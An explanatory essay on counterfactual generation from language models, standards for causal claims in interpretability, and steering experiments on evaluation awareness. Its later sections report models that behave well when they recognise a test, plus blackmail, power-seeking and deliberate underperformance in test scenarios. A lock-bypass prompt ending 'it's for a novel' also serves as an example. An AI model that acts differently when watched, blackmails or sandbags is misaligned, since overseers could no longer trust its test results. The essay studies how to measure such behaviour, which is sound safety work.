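The model began with "Sorry", but without the sentence it would have begun with "Sure". If the random number for "Sorry" had been 2 instead of 0.6, the model would have begun with "Sorry" with or without the sentence.

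Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at every token so that a rerun starting partway through an answer can reuse the original draws. Restarting with the same random seed doesn't ensure this. If the original answer used its tenth draw for the tenth token, a rerun that starts from the tenth token will use the first draw there. Saving the state takes a few integers per token, whereas saving the draws themselves would take one number per token for every entry in the vocabulary.

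Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island and ends up alone. Researchers changed only her name, to Maeve, and regenerated the story with the same random draws. The new story matched the old one word for word for two sentences, then diverged, and ended with Maeve reunited with a lost love. Across 4,000 single-token changes to answers from two models, text generated with the same draws stayed closer to the original than text generated with new draws.

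The method works less well once the two texts diverge. Each random number is tied to a token position, so if the new text contains one extra token, every later number applies at a different point in the sentence, even though the numbers themselves are unchanged.

### Same probabilities, different counterfactuals

Instead of using the Gumbel-max trick, a program could sample by drawing a single number between 0 and 1 and giving each token a stretch of that interval as long as its probability. If "Sorry" comes first, its stretch runs from 0 to 0.5 with the sentence and from 0 to 0.3 without it, so a draw of 0.4 gives "Sorry" only with the sentence. Without the sentence, the same draw gives "Sure" if "Sure" is next in the order and "Well" if "Well" is next.

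All these samplers produce identical probabilities with the sentence, and identical probabilities without it. But they disagree about what would have happened in the cases where the model began with "Sorry":

| Sampler | Still "Sorry" | "Sure" | "Well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 60% | 33% | 7% |
| Interval, "Sure" second | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Interval, "Well" second | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| New, unrelated draw | 30% | 50% | 20% |

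So the chance that this answer would have begun with "Sure" could be 0%, 33% or 40%, and further runs that record only the chosen tokens could not show which is right, however many there were. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that reusing Gumbel noise makes the original token more likely than a new draw would. In the table, its probability is 60% instead of 30%.

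Oberst and Sontag propose ruling out some samplers with a condition called *counterfactual stability*. It allows the outcome to switch to another option only if that option's probability has risen relative to the original option's. In their example, an interval sampler switches to an option that has become less likely, even though the original option's probability hasn't changed. The Gumbel-max trick never does this. Stability alone doesn't settle which sampler to use, because every switch in the first three rows of the table satisfies it. Chatzi and colleagues also cite a later argument that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and they add that the common practice of sampling only from the most probable tokens can violate stability.

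For a deployed model, one can identify the sampler by reading the code. If the developer also saved the sampler's random state, the counterfactual has a definite answer.

### Inferring the draw from the text

Usually nobody has saved the random state. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to infer plausible random numbers from the text alone, assuming a Gumbel sampler. If the model began with "Sorry", the total for "Sorry" must have been the highest. The algorithm samples a total for "Sorry", samples lower totals for the other tokens, and subtracts the log-probabilities to recover the random numbers. Doing this many times and reusing the numbers gives the first row of the table. The result is a distribution of counterfactuals, because many sets of random numbers could have produced the same text.

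They chose Gumbel noise partly because of precedent. They also prove that it is the only option if there are more than two tokens and the sampler adds independent noise from one distribution to each log-probability, then picks the token with the highest total. But that model of sampling comes from a 1927 theory of how people make choices, which is not evidence about how a company's software works.

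They used the method to ask how an edited model would have written existing sentences. They edited GPT-2 XL to place the Louvre in Rome and took 75 of the original model's sentences that mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. The museum was in Rome in about 55% of the counterfactual versions and still in Paris in the rest. Other details also changed, such as in a sentence about the museum's founding in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre, which became one about Rome, 1108 and Pope Hadrian.

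Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such changes to side effects of the edit or to associations the model had already learned. The second explanation seems likely here, since a pope is a more probable founder once the text mentions Rome. Their better evidence for side effects comes from continuations of random Wikipedia sentences, where the edit should have changed almost nothing. Even with the most precise method they tested, the typical distance between the original and counterfactual text was 10% to 15% of the text's length.

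Later researchers have used shared noise for other purposes. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) keeps the prompt and the random draws fixed while changing the model, and *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely a rewrite of a student's text follows the original.

### Counterfactuals about the people in a text

Some questions concern the events a model describes rather than its choice of tokens. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B Instruct generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same random draws. Income stayed the same or fell for most men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women changed to men. Comparing the median incomes of men and women in the original records would not have shown this, because the medians were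 the same. Regenerating the records with new draws could have shown the average effect. Reusing the draws also gives an answer for each person, but that answer depends on the sampler.

Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, describe a *sequence-driven structural causal model*, in which the user draws a causal graph to set which variables affect which and lists the sentences each variable can take. The variables in one example are two people's names, the weather, a choice between the gym and an outdoor run, and whether a marathon time improves or worsens. The language model picks a sentence for each variable given only the sentences for that variable's direct causes.

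To find out what would have happened if someone at the gym had run outside instead, the procedure keeps the names and the weather, replaces the sentence about the gym, and has the model regenerate everything downstream. This requires a record of all the background variables, including those hidden from the analyst. Regeneration uses new random draws, so the marathon result could change even if the gym sentence stayed the same. Bynum and Cho's main benchmark avoids this problem by using an outcome's log-probability, which involves no draw, instead of the outcome itself.

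The benchmark consists of simulated breast-cancer patients with 14 variables. Because both potential outcomes are known, it can test how well statistical methods estimate each patient's effect from ordinary data. Some methods did well when they had every variable. None did well when Bynum and Cho hid age, medical conditions, medication and menopausal status, and the error margins for individual effects were often too wide to be useful. These are effects within a simulation, not on real patients. They also don't show what a chat model would have written after reading the whole conversation, because each variable depends only on the text of its direct causes.

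### Blaming one phrase for one harmful answer

Suppose a user asks how to get past a certain lock, adds "it's for a novel", and receives instructions that the developer considers harmful. Oberst and Sontag note that in medical malpractice cases, a clinician is at fault only if the patient would have escaped harm "but for" the lapse in care. Similarly, saying that the phrase caused the harmful answer means that this answer would not have been harmful but for the phrase.

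To test the claim, an investigator has to choose an alternative, such as deleting the phrase or replacing it with "it's for a friend", and define "harmful" so that a change of wording alone doesn't count as a different outcome. The model version, hidden instructions, tool results and random draws must also stay the same. If all of these are on record, one rerun gives the answer for that alternative.

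Without the draws, the investigator can still run both prompts many times. Suppose 30% of the answers are harmful with the phrase and 5% without it. Out of every 100 draws, 30 lead to a harmful answer with the phrase, and at most 5 of those 30 would also do so without it. So the chance that this answer would have been harmless without the phrase is at least 25/30, or 83%, whichever sampler the software uses. If the rates were 30% and 25%, the minimum would be only 17%. A large average effect on the same prompt can therefore be good evidence for a claim about a single answer, but a small one does not settle whether the claim is true.

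The phrase may have contributed to the output even if deleting it changes nothing. If the user also wrote "I'm a locksmith" and either phrase was enough to produce the output, deleting one at a time would have no effect, so the investigator should also delete both. If deleting the phrase does change the output, that still doesn't show that the model treated the phrase as permission, which is a claim about what happened inside the network and needs evidence from the activations.

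Reruns also can't establish that the phrase was *the* cause. The answer would have been harmless too if the user had never asked about the lock, and perhaps if the developer's instructions had mentioned locks. Which of these factors to blame depends on what the user and the developer could reasonably have been expected to do.

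## Criteria for calling a finding causal

An investigator could draw several claims from the answer about the lock, from "deleting the phrase changes this answer" to "the model took the phrase as permission". Two position papers from 2026 propose rules for distinguishing such claims. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to define a claim precisely enough for others to compare it with the evidence. Lin and Liu ask them to publish the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim.

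### What a claim has to specify

Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state an estimand, an intervention class and an equivalence class. The *intervention class* is the set of manipulations that could measure the estimand, such as adding multiples of one vector at one layer. The *equivalence class* contains all the hypotheses that the available experiments can't distinguish. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them or weighing them won't show which is which, but holding a magnet near them will. Similarly, a researcher who can intervene as well as train probes may be able to distinguish two hypotheses that are equivalent for someone who can only train probes.

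In the earlier model, the answer depends only on the sum of two numbers, p and q, so adding any direction of the form (s, 1 − s) raises the sum by 1 and has the same effect on the answer. Steering alone therefore can't show which of these directions matches the concept. Finding that direction also requires data on how p and q vary across ordinary statements.

How small the class must be depends on how the result will be used. For sorting texts into two groups, Joshi and colleagues accept variables that the method has stretched, rotated or mixed linearly, because a straight boundary between the groups stays straight. Steering may need only the right block of related variables. Editing a single piece of knowledge needs the individual variables, so evidence that is strong enough for classification can be too weak for editing.

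On this account, the evidence for a claim can be too weak in two ways. It may come from a lower rung of Pearl's ladder than the claim, as when a probe's accuracy is cited as evidence of what the model uses. Or it may come from the right rung but be consistent with several explanations, as when two different circuits would reproduce a behaviour equally well.

Joshi and colleagues looked for such gaps in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers. They compared each claim's wording with what its method can establish, and found that readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean more than the method supports. They rated the claims by assigning common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" to rungs of the ladder, but note that these verbs may also reflect the conventions of the discipline. They attribute the gaps to the field's unsettled vocabulary. The study measures wording rather than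 error, and they don't conclude that half the findings are unreliable.

### Validation is not identification

Lin and Liu take their model from economics, where a paper on the effect of a job-training scheme normally explains early on why its comparison reveals that effect. They ask authors of interpretability papers to:

1. say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association
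2. name the identification strategy, meaning the reason why the evidence should single out the claimed cause
3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
4. test at least one core assumption, or show how the results change when it fails
5. explain what happens to the conclusions if the assumptions are wrong

The rules don't require potential outcomes, causal graphs or any other framework. Lin and Liu apply them to the indirect-object circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2. The assumptions would be that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't switch on a parallel pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour of interest.

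Their slogan, "validation is not identification", concerns the scores researchers report as evidence for a mechanism. Suppose a researcher patches a direction, and 95% of the patches produce the predicted answer. We would expect this result if the model normally uses that direction, but also if the patch opens a hidden pathway. Running ten times as many patches would make the 95% estimate more precise without favouring either explanation. To separate them, the researcher needs an experiment for which they predict different results, such as repeating the patches while holding later neurons within their normal ranges. The patches should then usually fail if they work through a hidden pathway that needs unusual values in single neurons.

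The effect of a patch is usually clear, but a paper needs more evidence to claim that it has found "the circuit" or "the honesty feature". A validation score can be evidence for a mechanism to the extent that rival explanations predict a lower score, which is why it helps to compare a probe with probes on randomised networks. A score on its own does not provide this evidence.

### How often do papers state their assumptions?

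Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of them. Five treated a validation score as support for a causal claim without distinguishing between the two, and three did so in part. The other two, by Makelov and colleagues and by Canby and colleagues, are critiques of such scores.

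One person did all the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts are not an estimate of how common the practice is. At least one code is open to dispute, since a paper can examine an assumption thoroughly without giving it a separate section. Lin and Liu record no test that could have falsified Wang and colleagues' account, but Wang and colleagues searched for sets of heads whose removal would show that their circuit was incomplete, and found one.

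In a second audit, two people independently coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. This result adds little evidence, because they saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and method type. An abstract doesn't list a paper's sections, so they were almost certain to find none.

The coders also disagreed about what counts as disclosing an assumption. They gave the same code to 57% of the papers, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Much of the disagreement was over informal remarks about a study's limitations. Lin and Liu counted 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as using a validation score in place of an identification argument, depending on how they resolved the disagreements. They regard the low agreement as support for their proposal, since coders would easily recognise clearly stated assumptions. They may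 be right, but unclear coding rules would produce the same disagreement.

The audit is therefore good evidence that some prominent papers have omitted such a section, but weak evidence for anything more exact. The proposal doesn't depend on how many papers omit it, because readers need to know what a causal claim assumes before they can challenge it.

Lin and Liu also consider the objection that a disclosure section would turn into boilerplate, and want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions from empty ones. For example, a critic can test "We assume that no other head takes over when we ablate these three" by ablating the three heads, but "We assume that our intervention is valid" is too vague to test.

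### Is it enough that a method works?

A more basic objection is that none of this matters if a method works. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 for a pragmatic approach, in which researchers choose measurable tasks that stand in for their ultimate goal and judge methods by how well they perform on those tasks. On this view, a steering vector that reliably prevents harmful answers is a success whether or not it matches a variable inside the model.

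Joshi and colleagues concede that such successes exist. For example, chess grandmasters have improved with the help of concepts that researchers extracted from a network. But they reply that success in tests may not carry over to other settings. Edits to a model's knowledge can disappear when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of text. Success on a stand-in task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would produce success on the stand-in but failure on the goal. They argue that this amounts to an identification requirement.

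The vectors that Luo and colleagues tested, for example, improved the model's answers to users who were wrong but usually worsened its answers to users who were right. A stand-in task with only mistaken users couldn't show whether a vector made the model more accurate or just more likely to disagree.

A pragmatist could answer that the remedy in that case was a better test. Including users who were right was enough to expose the problem, without anyone having to identify a variable inside the model. A developer who can draw test cases from the situations where people will use the method may need little else. Identification has a similar weakness because, as Joshi and colleagues accept, its guarantees rest on assumptions that may fail after deployment.

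Their reply is stronger where nobody can sample the situations that matter, such as attacks that nobody has invented yet or cases where a model doesn't think it is being tested. Success on tests that the model can recognise can't settle how it will behave elsewhere, however many it passes. Settling this requires an argument about why the model behaves as it does in the tests.

### A working list

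The checks below draw on the two proposals and on the ways earlier experiments went wrong. The example is a vector that makes the model refuse more often when a researcher adds it at layer 15.

| What to check | Wording if the study passes | Wording if it fails, or nobody checked |
|---|---|---|
| Are the unit, treatment and comparison explicit? | "Adding this vector at layer 15, compared with no change, raises the refusal rate by 12 points" | "Steering had some effect on refusals" |
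| Did the experimenter set the treatment? | "Raises", "prevents", "causes" | "Predicts", "goes with" |
| Did anything else change with it? | "Representing a request as harmful raises refusals" | "Adding this vector raises refusals" |
| Does the effect depend on other components or on the context? | "The vector raises refusals by about 12 points in every context tested" | "It raises refusals by 12 points on average, and may lower them in some contexts" |
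| Is the altered state one that the model could reach in ordinary use? | "This pathway can produce refusals in ordinary use" | "The altered model refuses more often" |
| Do control interventions do much less? | "This direction raises refusals" | "Changing the activations this much raises refusals" |
| Have rival explanations failed a test? | "The model refuses because it registers harm" | "The result fits the idea that the model registers harm" |
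| How varied were the prompts and models? | "In these five models, on requests of these kinds" | "In this model, on these 500 prompts" |

The first check comes before the others because it defines what they test. As part of it, the researcher chooses what "harmful" means and writes the definition down. Under the second check, a study without an experiment can sometimes justify a causal verb through its design, as Lesci and colleagues' comparison of strings on either side of a vocabulary cutoff did, but it must state the extra assumptions. An experimenter can also set less than the claim requires. For example, assigning whole prompts at random sets the prompts but not their politeness.

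A researcher can find out what else changed by setting the same concept in several ways and seeing whether the effects agree. Patching in both directions is an easy check for interaction. This check matters most when the measured effect is zero, because other heads could be compensating, so the result does not establish that the patched head does nothing.

Specific rival explanations need their own tests in addition to control interventions. A random vector of equal length tests whether any change of that size would have the same effect. It does not test whether, for instance, the original vector makes the model more cautious about every request, harmful or not. If the vector does that, the model should also refuse more harmless requests, so the researcher has to test some of those.

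Which checks a finding must pass depends on how it will be used, so the checks can't be added up into a score. A company that will ship the steered model can ignore whether the altered state is natural, but it needs to test varied prompts. A researcher who wants to explain the original model's refusals may need fewer prompts, but must check that the altered state is natural and consider rival explanations.

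### Suppressing a model's awareness of tests

Developers test chat models before release in invented situations where the models could do harm. A model that recognises the situation as a test may behave well for that reason alone, a problem researchers call *evaluation awareness*.

In 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. For the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%.

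People may draw three claims from this result:

- subtracting the vector raises misbehaviour in these scenarios
- recognising a test lowers misbehaviour in these scenarios
- the model would misbehave more in real use than in tests

The experiment tested only the first claim. The unit is one run of one scenario, the treatment is subtracting a particular vector at a particular strength, and the comparison is the same model without steering. The researchers set the treatment, so "raises" is the right verb for that claim, but the other two claims need more evidence.

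### Did only the awareness change?

According to the recorded talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Anthropic's researchers steered against some of the features that had become much more prominent during alignment training. This may have changed more than the model's awareness of tests. If those features also carry something else that alignment training strengthened, such as reluctance to do harm, subtracting them could cause misbehaviour even in a model that never noticed a test.

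*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* splits a direction that separates evaluation from deployment into a part for recognising the situation and a part for choosing what to do. Only the first should be called "awareness", but a vector made from the difference between the two settings will contain both.

Parts of one vector can work against each other. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* steered Qwen3.6-27B with a vector made from pairs of prompts, one saying that software would grade the answers and the other saying that a person would. In a rushed replication, a commenter on the post split the vector into one part for the evaluator and one for the criterion.

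| Steering | Power-seeking score |
|---|---|
| None | 19 |
| Whole vector | 33 |
| Evaluator part | 42 |
| Criterion part | 13 |
| Random vector | 24 |

The split suggests that one part of the vector increases power-seeking and the other reduces it, although a single quick replication can't establish this. Someone who saw only the rise from 19 to 33 might instead say that expecting automated grading increases power-seeking.

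### The replication on GLM-5

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's experiment on Claude because Claude's weights are not public. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's Model Transparency team tried the method on GLM-5, a large model with public weights, and published the results as *Reproducing steering against evaluation awareness in a large open-weight model*.

Smith reports in *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests* that the UK AISI team used the blackmail scenario and steered all layers at once, as Anthropic had done. The team tried vectors for evaluation awareness as well as control vectors from pairs of sentences unrelated to tests or ethics, such as "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and the same sentence with "top" instead of "bottom".

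The book vector changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. Steering towards the top shelf led to no blackmail, and in many runs the model said it was in an evaluation. Smith's article is an AI-generated summary that gives no rates, so it supports calling the two effects comparable but doesn't support any particular ratio.

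A control shows what happens when the concept is absent, and the unrelated vectors showed that blackmail can change just as much without it. Smith concludes that developers should rely less on unrelated vectors as a baseline because they are not neutral. That conclusion seems wrong, because a milder control would make the awareness vector look more specific without making it so.

Random vectors are a milder control, and they give a different result. In the automated grading experiment, a random vector moved the power-seeking score only from 19 to 24. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that one awareness vector moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Random controls had substantially smaller effects, but so did the other awareness vectors. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to most of what the model computes,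 so it is probably an easier control to beat than the difference between two real sentences or Luo and colleagues' main directions of variation.

However, the book vector may be related to test awareness after all. Steering towards the top shelf increased talk of evaluations as well as preventing blackmail, so the vector might work by changing the model's awareness of tests. If so, the result would support the link between awareness and good behaviour, but it would still count against naming a vector after the sentences it came from. Alternatively, many disturbances of this size might affect talk of evaluations and blackmail separately. To start telling these explanations apart, researchers could measure the cosine between the book vector and the awareness vectors, or remove whatever they share and steer with the rest.

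### Runs in which the model doesn't mention a test

The replication also found that misbehaviour could rise and then fall as steering got stronger. One vector made the model mention evaluations less often, but also made it misbehave less in the runs where it didn't mention them.

That second result is harder to interpret than it seems. In an invented example, a model without steering mentions the test in 80 of 100 runs and behaves well in all 80, but blackmails in 10 of the other 20. With steering, it mentions the test in only 40 of 100 runs and blackmails in 18 of the other 60. The blackmail rate among runs that don't mention the test has fallen from 50% to 30%.

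But without steering, the model would have mentioned the test in 40 of those 60 runs, so those 40 are new to the group. If 8 of them end in blackmail, and the original 20 still produce 10 cases, the total is 18. Steering has then added 8 cases without preventing any, and the rate in the group has fallen only because the group has changed. The overall rates, 10% and 18%, don't have this problem. Researchers face the same selection problem when they keep only the reasoning traces in which a deleted idea never returns.

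### An unusual state that the model might notice

Nobody knows whether a model could reach the steered state in ordinary use, and steering every layer at once makes it less likely that it could. The institute's team checked that GLM-5 could still solve maths problems and call software functions. Those results make general damage a less likely explanation, but the check could not rule out a hidden pathway from the vector to blackmail, because such a pathway would leave those abilities intact.

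Another worry, specific to this experiment, is that the model might notice the steering that is supposed to stop it from noticing a test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations. The best detected 95.5% of vectors for concepts it hadn't met in this training and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms on unaltered runs. Because these models had special training, the result shows that the information is available to a model but doesn't show that Claude or GLM-5 uses it. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* raises the concern about the Opus 4.6 tests but doesn't claim that it affected them. If a model did notice the steering, it would have a new reason to suspect a test and behave well, so the measured effect would be too small.

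### A model with a known response to tests

*Tim Hua's Shortform* discussed the Claude Sonnet 4.5 experiments in the week of the model's release. Hua and colleagues also built a model that helps with the question of rival explanations, described in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*. They trained it on documents saying that it uses Python type hints (optional labels in code) when someone is evaluating it but not after deployment, and on others saying that it recognises evaluations. They then added a steering vector, and the model wrote code during evaluations as if in deployment.

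This is evidence against the rival explanation that the vector works only by making a model less ethical, since that would not obviously change the model's use of type hints, which are morally neutral. So steering can suppress a learned response to tests. But the researchers had planted this response themselves, as Liu and Chen had planted their pathways, so they knew what to look for. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have no such response, or one with a different structure.

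*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* examines whether a direction for "I'm being evaluated" in Llama 3.1 8B drives deliberate underperformance or only correlates with it. The direction distinguished prompts framed as evaluations from prompts framed as deployment fairly well, with a score of about 0.81 where 0.5 is chance, but it did not detect underperformance. In that model at least, a direction can carry information about tests without accounting for what the model does in them.

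The effects also do not carry over reliably from one model to another. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) steered test awareness in several open models and found that compliance with harmful requests changed by different amounts, and sometimes in different directions.

### What the evidence warrants

For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the well-supported claim is that subtracting this vector raised misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8% in Anthropic's scenarios. That is reason enough not to take the 0% at face value. A plausible explanation is that recognising tests keeps the model from misbehaving, but after the GLM-5 result, better evidence is needed to show that the effect is specific to awareness. According to Smith, the institute's team also thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably reveal real changes in behaviour under evaluation,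 but wants more work before anyone relies on them.

The claim about real use goes further. The steered model was in an invented scenario, with a vector subtracted that no user will subtract, so 8% is not an estimate of how often it misbehaves for customers. The true rate could be higher, if the steering suppressed only part of the awareness, or lower, if the vector directly caused some of the misbehaviour. Ivanov reports that before the release of Opus 4.6, the outside evaluator Apollo Research didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

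One such experiment would change the prompt instead of the activations. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that evaluation awareness disappears, even in capable models, when researchers remove instructions that ask the model to reflect on its own thinking. This edit leaves the model in a state that ordinary prompts produce. It has its own side effects, since a model that reflects less may also behave worse, but they are unlikely to match those of a steering vector. If misbehaviour rose by a similar amount under both treatments, and rose much less under dozens of vectors for unrelated concepts such as bookshelves, it would be reasonable to write that the model behaves better because it recognises the test.
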